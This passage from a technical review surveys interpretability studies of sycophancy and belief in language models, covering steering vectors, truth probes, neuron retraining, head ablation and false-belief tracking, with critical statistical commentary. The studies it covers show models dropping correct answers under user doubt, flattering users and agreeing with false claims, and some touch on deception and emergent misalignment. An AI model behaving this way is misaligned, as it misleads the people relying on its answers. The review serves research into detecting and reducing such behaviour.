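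If a model switches in 31% of cases and an intervention does nothing, two groups of 20 independent cases will often differ by 10 or 15 points by chance, and the 95% range for the difference is about ±29 points. With 130 cases in each group, the range is still about ±11 points, too wide to confirm a drop of 5 to 7. Detecting a drop of 6 points reliably would take nearly 900 cases per group. Trying several methods and pursuing the one with the best pilot result makes a false success even more likely.

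One of haliseker's probes had a similar flaw. It predicted with an AUROC of 0.788 whether the model would switch, but knowing only which dilemma the model was answering gave 0.783. Once haliseker removed the differences between dilemmas, a linear probe scored 0.54, close to chance. On a given dilemma, the activations before the model began reasoning were almost identical whether or not it later switched, so contrasting the two outcomes at that point could reveal very little.

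In a final check on one borderline dilemma, steering with the intended vector, its reverse and a random vector all increased sycophancy. haliseker suggests that any disturbance to the reasoning makes the model conform, but a single dilemma can't establish that, and random vectors reduced sycophancy in Kelkar and colleagues' tests on Qwen 3 32B. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of random vectors in every model they study.

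Some other evidence suggests that reasoning models are harder to steer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used 470 test items covering 11 cognitive biases, such as neglect of base rates. They found that a direction that controlled these biases in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to a reasoning model with the same architecture.

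## Where sycophancy has been found in the model

Researchers have looked for sycophancy in MLPs, attention heads, experts and autoencoder features. Several groups report that a small share of a model's parts accounts for much of the sycophancy. Another group switched off the features that responded most strongly and saw no improvement.

### Retraining 3% of the neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien and colleagues searched for sycophancy in the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took questions from public datasets such as ELI5 and had another model, Gemini, answer each one twice, once as written and once with a false belief added to the prompt. For example, one question asks what the German Die Brücke artists are associated with, and Gemini answers Expressionism. When the prompt adds that an expert panel has chosen the Impressionists, Gemini's answer agrees with the panel.

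This contrast changes both the prompt and the answer, so it mixes the stated belief with agreement with that belief. Gemini also wrote both answers, so the Gemma models were processing another model's sycophancy.

The researchers applied their SAE probe to nine layers of the 2B model and eleven layers of the 9B model. They kept the top-scoring neurons that together made up 20% of the total weight, which came to 3.2% of the neurons in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.

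In this study, "neuron" seems to mean a coordinate of the vector that the MLP reads from and writes to, rather than a hidden unit. The list of scores is as long as the MLP's input, and the researchers unfroze the weights attached to the matching input and output coordinates. Each input coordinate feeds every hidden unit in its layer, so editing "3% of neurons" is less local than it sounds.

They then retrained only those weights, using replies that resist the false belief. Lower scores in the table mean less sycophancy, except in the row on neutral cases.

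| Benchmark | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user over a friend | −0.28 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Mirrors the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| Favours an idea because it is the user's | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Accepts delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| Open-ended questions, sycophantic cases | 37.04% | 37.04% | 33.33% | 44.44% |
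| Open-ended questions, neutral cases (higher is better) | 69.23% | 61.54% | 69.23% | 69.23% |
| Perez questions on language research | 91.26% | 50.00% | 98.59% | 83.36% |
| Perez questions on philosophy | 90.35% | 50.15% | 98.71% | 60.81% |
| Perez questions on politics | 50.22% | 79.60% | 74.20% | 86.13% |

The largest improvements are on language research and philosophy. On politics, sycophancy rose by 29 points in the 2B model and 12 in the 9B model, although the paper's text lists politics among the benchmarks that improved. Acceptance of delusional statements also rose in both models. The 2B model got better on three measures and worse on five, while the 9B model got better on five and worse on three. The open-ended test has only 53 questions, so one answer changes either of its rows by about 4 points.

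The two scores of almost exactly 50% need a further check, because a model that always picked the same letter would also score 50% on a set with balanced letters. The scores alone don't show whether the model has stopped deferring or whether its answers no longer depend on the content of the options.

The researchers also selected neurons with a probe trained on raw activations, without the autoencoder. The two probes gave their largest weights to very different neurons, but retraining either set brought the 2B model's score on language research to about 50% and its score on philosophy to between 50% and 54%. Retraining can teach a model a new behavior through weights that had little to do with the old one, so these results are weak evidence that sycophancy was located in the selected neurons.

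### Attention heads that respond to doubt

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares conversations in which a model changes a correct answer after "are you sure?" with those in which it keeps the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLPs. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, came close. The researchers then steered each kind of component along its probe's direction and measured how often the model changed a correct answer.

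| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |

The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, with each model first answering about half correctly. If so, steering the heads would have cut Gemma's reversals from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. It would have cut Llama's from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, well beyond the effect of a random direction. The MLP and residual-stream directions did no better than random ones in Llama, even though their probes were accurate. On two other question sets, head steering reduced reversals by 1 to 8 percentage points.

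The selected heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, while heads with low probe accuracy spread their attention over the whole conversation. Steering may therefore work by weakening the influence of the user's doubt. But the apology is part of the sycophantic response, so some of these heads may only be tracking what the model has just written.

Besides the early heads that carry the user's opinion, Chen and colleagues found later heads that retrieve the answer. These encode the correct answer when the user gives no opinion, but the user's answer when they give one. With the same method, the opinion signal is spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

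Other work gives reasons to test heads causally before labeling them by function. *Gotta Catch them all* ablates 96 heads in six layers under its three sycophantic system prompts. For 26 of them, ablation disrupted one kind of sycophancy at least 1.5 times as much as the other two, but no head was selective for either of those two. Two heads that the researchers had expected to be selective made almost no difference when ablated. Only ablation revealed the head most specific to sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that the heads shared by sycophancy and lying are enough to produce sycophancy in four models.

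### Heads and experts in mixture-of-experts models

Hassani and colleagues searched the mixture-of-experts models OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite at several levels of detail. They kept a component only if it passed their patching tests for necessity and sufficiency more clearly than a control component of the same type. They kept 8 attention heads in OLMoE, 10 in Qwen and 13 in Granite, all in the middle to late layers. They also kept 5 experts in OLMoE and 6 in Granite, but none in Qwen.

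The failure to find sycophancy experts in Qwen may be an artefact of the search method. The search compares tokens sent to an expert with tokens sent elsewhere, so it can't detect Qwen's shared experts, which process every token. These shared experts could still contribute to sycophancy.

The researchers then tried to remove the push by editing the selected components. If o is a component's output, d the belief direction, d̂ the same direction scaled to length 1, and c the strength, their two kinds of subtraction are

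constant: o − c‖d‖d̂

conditional: o − c(o · d̂)d̂

Suppose d has length 2 and c is 1. A head's output extends 3 units along the belief direction when the user states an opinion, and 0 units when the user doesn't. Constant subtraction takes 2 from both values, giving 1 and −2, so it leaves some of the signal in the first case and disturbs the second, which had no signal to remove. Conditional subtraction sets the first to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. A third method trains a gate that sets how much of d to subtract from each component based on its activation.

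The table shows what share of the belief push each edit removed, and the edited model's scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) as percentages of the unedited model's scores.

| Edit | Model | Push removed | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | OLMoE | 42% | 72% | 92% |
| Constant | Qwen | 31% | 65% | 93% |
| Constant | Granite | 38% | 75% | 99% |
| Conditional | OLMoE | 77% | 100% | 86% |
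| Conditional | Qwen | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Conditional | Granite | 60% | 103% | 80% |
| Learned gate | OLMoE | 90% | 115% | 82% |
| Learned gate | Qwen | 63% | 111% | 85% |
| Learned gate | Granite | 32% | 115% | 89% |

The 90% figure comes from one method in one model, and the same method removed only 32% of the push in Granite. The conditional edits removed more of the push than constant subtraction in most cases and preserved mathematics much better, but they lowered general knowledge more. Conditional subtraction also cut Granite's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 66% of its original value. Hassani and colleagues edited only the token where the model picks a multiple-choice answer, so these results don't show how the edits would affect a written reply.

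Two simpler interventions did worse. Telling the models to be objective increased the push by 8% to 29%. Steering the router away from experts associated with the belief removed 23% to 41% of the push but worsened performance in mathematics. Choosing different experts therefore reduces sycophancy less than editing what the components compute.

### A medical model where the top features made no difference

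*Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) studied MedGemma-27B, a model trained for medicine. The model answered 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, with and without the claim that "most of your colleagues believe" a wrong answer. It switched from the right answer to the suggested one in 135 cases.

A few features in layers 27 and 28 had very large differences in activation between the two versions of these 135 questions. Ablating those features corrected none of the answers. Subtracting them with extra strength didn't help either.

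Steering a whole layer worked somewhat better. Subtracting the average difference at layer 29 restored the right answer in 21.9% of cases, and the model still got 91.2% of the questions right when there was no hint. The researchers also sorted the questions into two groups by how their activations shifted and used a separate direction for each. This restored the right answer in 29.2% of cases but lowered accuracy without a hint to 73.0%, a loss they consider too large for clinical use.

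Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the model spreads sycophancy over many features that change quickly from layer to layer. They cite a Jaccard overlap of only 33% between the 100 most affected features in layer 26 and those in layer 27. But that overlap means the two lists share about 50 features, half of each list. The failed ablation shows that the ablated features weren't necessary. A different small set might have been, since the researchers chose features by how strongly they responded, not by their effect on the answer.

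### Why the searches disagree

The groups disagree partly because they searched different parts of the model. A search restricted to MLPs can't find the attention heads that carry the user's opinion, and a probe on the residual stream can be accurate at many layers without showing which component produced the signal.

The groups also count components differently. Hassani and colleagues' selected components include six whole attention blocks and three whole expert blocks in OLMoE, as well as individual heads and experts. Editing all of these removed 90% of the push, which is compatible with sycophancy being fairly widespread inside them.

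The contrasts also differ. Hassani and colleagues used opinion questions like Harjit's, which often have no correct answer. Chen and colleagues used wrong answers suggested by the user, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* used expressions of doubt that don't suggest another answer. In the medical study, the belief is attributed to colleagues, so the model could be following a supposed expert consensus rather than deferring to the user.

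Chen and colleagues' comparison shows that differences between models explain some of the remaining variation in results. Separating these causes would require running the neuron, head and feature searches on one model with one set of prompts, and scoring all three by the same causal test.

### Agreement, praise and opinion

The searches might also disagree because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours with different mechanisms. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using arithmetic and simple facts that the model already knew. If a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5," and the model replies that the answer is 5, that is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. The researchers also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some of the replies, whether or not the user was right. They then computed separate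 directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately in later layers. The early layers therefore seem to represent only that the reply agrees, and the middle layers separate agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

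Steering also separated the behaviours. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over all layers, and changed no other behaviour by more than 1.0. The separation was less complete for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding figures were 38.8 and 7.9.

Adding the direction rarely made the model contradict users who were right, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply represent falsehood. That was a possible explanation because sycophantic agreement always contains a false answer here, while genuine agreement contains a true one.

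The distinction was less clear in longer conversations, where a user repeats a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on the number of times Qwen changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

A single "sycophancy" vector can change both agreement and praise even if the model represents them separately. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, (1, 0) for agreement and (0, 1) for praise. A contrast whose positive examples contain both will give (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Adding this vector moves the model's activations along both directions. A steering vector that works is therefore not evidence that sycophancy has a single source, and a list of neurons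 found with the same contrast could mix neurons for agreement with neurons for praise.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* divides agreement further, into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model stays neutral, then adopts the user's view. The researchers trained a probe on each type and tested each probe on both types. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

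| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to use nearly the same direction for opinion and factual sycophancy, since its steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama the similarity was −0.11. Steering Llama with the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by 19.

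Using two separate vectors also reduced sycophancy in Llama more than using one combined vector. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 7% with two vectors and 14% with one, and the lowest rate of factual sycophancy was 9% with two and 11% with one. Some of that gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

These results suggest that neurons found by starting from the opinion questions in the Perez collection could plausibly also help explain why Gemma-3-12B says "Sydney", but that they might have little to do with that answer in Llama-3.1-8B.

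In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched the same Llama model for SAE features linked to sycophancy. They had the model rewrite a neutral answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, then kept the features whose average activation rose or stayed the same with each step in one direction. The sycophantic features were mixed, with automated labels that include formal honorific greetings, submissive actions in role-play and grandiose claims of authority.

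Setting the selected features to zero gave a sycophancy score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for persona vectors and 0.47 for features chosen from an ordinary two-sided contrast. The test had only 50 scenarios, so the gap between 0.33 and 0.43 is about twice its standard error. Prompting the model not to be sycophantic also gave a score of 0.33. Graded examples may select better features than two-sided ones, but judging by their labels, the selected features seem to cover ceremony and submissiveness as well as agreement.

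### Vectors built for other purposes

Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors for critical roles, such as Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, can reduce sycophancy about as much as a vector built for that purpose. In Gemma 2 27B, the Skeptic vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 9.6 points, and the purpose-built vector lowered it by 8.9. The Skeptic vector might add a tendency to object that outweighs the model's tendency to agree, without changing the components that produce the agreement.

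The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen 3 32B, the other model tested. Random vectors of the same size barely affected Gemma, and the three roles had effects 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average.

The vectors for roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator had small, inconsistent effects on sycophancy in Gemma. They should have increased it if these vectors acted on a single scale from critical to agreeable. Qwen was a poor test of this because it already gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time. A role's name also didn't reliably predict the direction of its effect. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from them did.

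With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims in the test, half of them true and half false, so the role vectors didn't make it disagree with everything. But the researchers chose the steering strength using sycophancy questions, so the method needed some data about sycophancy.

### Recognising that someone is there

*No Matter Who You Are* suggests that a chat model becomes sycophantic partly because, earlier in its computation, it registers that it is speaking to someone. The paper calls this property addressivity and uses three contrasts to look for it: the model's own chat format versus a format it wasn't trained on, an instruction to reply versus an instruction to continue a text, and first-person versus third-person wording. From each contrast, it takes the SAE features that differ most.

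They used these features to steer the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured several kinds of sycophancy.

| Model | Comparisons with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 58 of 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 54 of 60 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0 of 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 4 of 32 |

In the Gemma chat model, the feature for being asked to reply raised how often the model dropped a correct answer, from 75% to 85%. Random features had no such effect. Two of the contrasts gave the same feature in the Llama chat model, so the comparisons aren't all independent, but the difference between base and chat models is too large for this overlap to explain.

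The base models can also tell who is being addressed. Removing the addressivity directions generally made both the base and chat models worse at identifying whom the next speaker in a group conversation was talking to. Chat training therefore seems to have linked this existing ability to agreement.

To test that link inside the model, the researchers ablated an addressivity feature and measured a separate sycophancy feature. In the Llama chat model, the sycophancy feature's activation fell by 98% on exam questions and by 100% on posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly. In the base model, it rose by 6% on the exam questions and fell by 64% on the posts. In Gemma's chat model, it rose by 11% on the exam questions and fell by 74% on the posts. The evidence that addressivity contributes to sycophancy is therefore good for Llama and mixed for Gemma.

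In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether models defer to one particular addressee. They trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on conversations in which the label "John" replaced "user", then compared John with five other names. The name made little difference to how often the models abandoned correct answers. The 2B model did so 56% of the time with John and 59% with the others, and the 9B model did so 55% of the time with John and 54% with the others.

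Most of the change came from the first stage of training, in which the models imitated example conversations. In the 9B model, the score for validating people who asked whether they had behaved badly rose from 0.04 to 0.45 in that stage, and to 0.49 after preference training. Preference training can increase sycophancy, but these models were already sycophantic before it.

Addressivity may also confound a condition contrast. Adding "I think it's Sydney" to a question introduces an opinion, but it also makes it more obvious that a person is speaking. A neuron that responds to the addition could be responding to either change. Adding a neutral first-person remark such as "I'm doing a quiz" to the other prompt would help to tell them apart.

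## Finding directions and neurons for belief

To find what a model itself treats as true, researchers usually contrast true statements with false ones.

### Contrasting true and false statements

The simplest recipe is again a difference of means, here at the last token of statements such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia":

θ = mean(activations on true statements) − mean(activations on false statements)

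The result, θ, is a truth direction, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) used as the weights of a probe. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that this probe generalized across Marks and Tegmark's datasets better than the alternatives. Moving activations along θ also did the most to make a model call a false statement true.

This method needs labels, so researchers can only find a direction using statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

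1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the answer word itself doesn't dominate.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

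consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, and one that always outputs 0 has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1. Both losses are low only when the probe gives one version a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

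On ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that put questions with wrong answers before the real question. These prompts lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They mostly didn't mislead the other models, so this evidence that a probe can recover knowledge a model doesn't express comes from a single model.

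Neither loss measures truth, so other features can satisfy both. For example, a probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for questions about Europe, and the reverse for all other questions, has zero loss on both, although it only detects the topic. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023, and showed that such methods fail in practice when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the two versions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the second step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the answer word, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

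Probes trained with labels were also unreliable. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann retested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included sentences with "not", even when the probes' training data included other negated sentences.

### Four requirements for a belief

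These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, to propose four criteria that a representation must meet before it makes sense to call it a belief.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" reads as true |
| Coherence | It stays consistent under negation, "and", "or" and rewording | "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" reads as false |
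| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | The same direction works for animals and arithmetic |
| Use | The model draws on it to produce its output | Pushing the statement towards "false" changes answers that depend on it |

All four criteria come in degrees, and a probe can meet the first two, accuracy and coherence, well without detecting belief. Researchers can only measure accuracy on settled facts, where truth coincides with being easy to verify online or with what most Westerners believe. Coherence has the same weakness, because what most Westerners believe is also roughly consistent under negation.

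Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because if a model tracked truth differently for each subject, nobody could read its beliefs on a new one. Use is the hardest criterion to test. If shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper in the rain, that is evidence of use. But a model trying to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, so researchers need some idea of what the model is doing before they can predict how a belief should affect its answers.

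Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth could be a means of predicting text, just as humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction, track the truth in some areas because it helps them reproduce. They leave open whether any language model meets their criteria for belief.

### Negation, logic and new subjects

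In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier probes had failed on negated statements more because the models were weak than because the probes were. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in the Llama-2-7B models. They succeeded on four in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

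Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, so a probe could pass by doing barely better than chance. When the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were replaced with random numbers as a control, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 with the trained weights, so the direction comes from training the model, not from training the probe. In the trained model, the probes also carried over from single statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did noticeably worse with "or".

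The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. By the middle layers, such a probe classified both kinds correctly. One explanation is that the early layers encode whether the city and the country match, and a match makes a sentence true without "not" and false with it. Bao and colleagues read their 8B models at layers 12 and 13. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, the signal that reverses under negation and a general truth signal each explained about a third of the truth-related variance.

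The same problem affects a search for single neurons. In this invented example, two neurons respond to four statements about Australia's capital.

| Statement | True? | Neuron T | Neuron M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney is the capital | No | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney is not the capital | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Canberra is not the capital | No | 0 | 1 |

If the contrast set contains only the first two statements, both neurons have a difference of 1 and tie for first place. With all four statements, neuron T's difference stays at 1 and neuron M's falls to 0. Neuron M only detects the match between Canberra and Australia, so a researcher who leaves out negations could easily mistake it for a belief neuron.

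There is weaker evidence that models encode truth along the same direction for all kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple facts and found that they performed much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the model did encode the information, but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Truth directions also shift when the prompt tells the model to judge correctness.

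Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They tested definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths and found directions at every level of generality, from nearly universal to specific to one domain. Probes transferred well between most of these domains but failed on sycophantic lies. Training on all domains together restored good performance, so a general direction exists. But the domain-specific directions steered the models more effectively, so there is stronger evidence that the models use those than that they use the general one.

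### Likelihood, plausibility and agreement with the context

A truth probe might instead measure how likely a sentence is to appear in text, how plausible it sounds, or how well it fits what came before, and there is some evidence for each. Azaria and Mitchell's probes correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between truth and widely held opinion. They also didn't test whether the models use the directions.

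Negated sentences are the best evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the probe measures only how common a sentence is. People rarely write "Paris is not in Australia", but probes in the middle layers classify it as true. The probe could still be measuring widely held opinion, since nearly everyone would accept that sentence. Testing this requires statements for which popular opinion is wrong, such as common misconceptions.

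Schouten and colleagues tested how context affects a probe's score. They gave models a premise, such as a picture described as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". Relevant premises changed the probe's score for the hypothesis, as they should. But for probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often moved the score about as far. Training with premises reduced these effects in Llama-2-7B, but they were still 0.4 to 0.8 times as large as the relevant premise's effect.

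Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. In the later layers, the tuned model's scores depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradict its own assessment. A user's claim that Australia's capital is Sydney is also an earlier assertion, so a truth probe could respond to it for the same reason.

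In a causal test on Llama-2-13B, the researchers moved the activations of a premise towards "false", and the measured probability of hypotheses that followed from it fell by up to ten percentage points. This is partial evidence that the model uses the direction, because changing the premise's activations also affected related statements. But the researchers measured that probability with the same probe direction, so the test doesn't show that the model's answers changed.

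A probe could also track what the model is about to say. If the model says only true things during the probe's training, its output always matches the right answer, so the training data can't distinguish the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained only on truthful contexts identified the right answer in the middle layers, but their predictions were inverted in later ones. A score below chance during deception therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the right answer. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive examples and varying which output symbol stands for the right answer.

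### Do models believe what a character says?

For their role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five general character types from past eras. For each of these 15 characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

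They trained truth probes on 1,600 ordinary statements and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Lift is the change in this score after an intervention. They also had the model assert a false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a final test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

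| Training | Lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview, then on the model's own descriptions of itself in that role. It changed behaviour about as much as emergent misalignment did but moved the truth signal less than half as far. Qwen showed the same order, with lifts of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

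When challenged, the same fine-tuned models defended true statements 65% of the time if the character would have accepted them, so a general tendency to give in easily doesn't explain the first row. Probe scores also partly matched the models' behaviour on individual statements. The defence rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below the mean to 27% for those one standard deviation above.

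The lifts aren't fully comparable. The emergent misalignment figure covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, the category that moved most, while the other two rows average over everything the character believed. But when the researchers trained a character model on the same amount of data as the misaligned one, it still moved less.

They acknowledge several confounds. The probe may track coherence or likelihood, and the characters' beliefs are plausible falsehoods, unlike most of the false statements in its training data. The results give this worry some support. After fine-tuning, these beliefs scored 0.43 on Llama's scale, an increase of only 0.05. They must therefore have scored near 0.38 before it, more than a third of the way to true, when the model wasn't playing a character. However, the direction separating what a character would believe from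 what they would reject was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe isn't just detecting what the character would say.

The text format also changed, from plain sentences in training to chat-formatted ones in use. The probe still worked at Llama's layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but fell to chance between layers 24 and 30. According to the paper's text, the 0.12 for Open Character Training comes from layer 30. At layer 56, that training raised the characters' beliefs by 0.20 more than it raised the falsehoods they would have rejected.

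Training can also rotate the truth direction. The directions before and after emergent misalignment training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, so the researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model. The original probe's lifts for emergent misalignment were at least as large as the retrained probe's, so retraining didn't create them.

### What someone else believes

To track a character's mistaken belief, a model must store both what the character believes and what is true, then give the answer that fits the question. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* studies prompts of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It searches for small subspaces (sets of a few directions) that change the answer when copied from one prompt into another.

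They found two kinds of subspace. The first stores a colour regardless of who believes it, since a subspace trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in three models. The second acts at the end of the question and selects which colour to report. In every test, copying it from a prompt about another object switched the answer between the real colour and the one Anna believed, and never brought in the other object's colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief selector from an ordinary run cut accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect.

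A probe at the colour word classified the colour as believed or real with perfect accuracy, even though the subspace that stores the colour didn't separate the two. For sycophancy, this suggests that a contrast measured at the word "Sydney" may find components that store a named answer regardless of who named it. Components that mark the answer as the user's opinion could act later, where the model prepares its reply.

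Sahin and colleagues found a similar split among the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using stories in which an object moves without a character's knowledge. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mainly signalled whether the character's information was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 mainly retrieved the answer. Reversing the out-of-date signal in the residual stream moved the retrieving heads' attention from the object's old location to its new one, or vice versa.

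They then steered 22 of the earlier heads with directions from three sources. On stories about beliefs, the direction from outdated photographs moved the answer margin by 23.2 logits, the one from beliefs themselves by 20.9, and the one from Python code by 15.6. Transfer to code was weaker. There, the belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the effect of the code direction. The signal is therefore shared but not identical across tasks. The study used only three story templates with two possible answers each, so a belief-specific mechanism could still exist for harder cases, such as what Alice thinks Bob believes.

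Steering a model along the directions from Zhu and colleagues' probes improved its performance on false-belief stories. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this also worked on tasks the probes hadn't been trained on, which suggests that the model uses these representations. It also reports that Bortoletto and colleagues found that larger and instruction-tuned models represent other people's beliefs more reliably, but that irrelevant details of the prompt change these representations.

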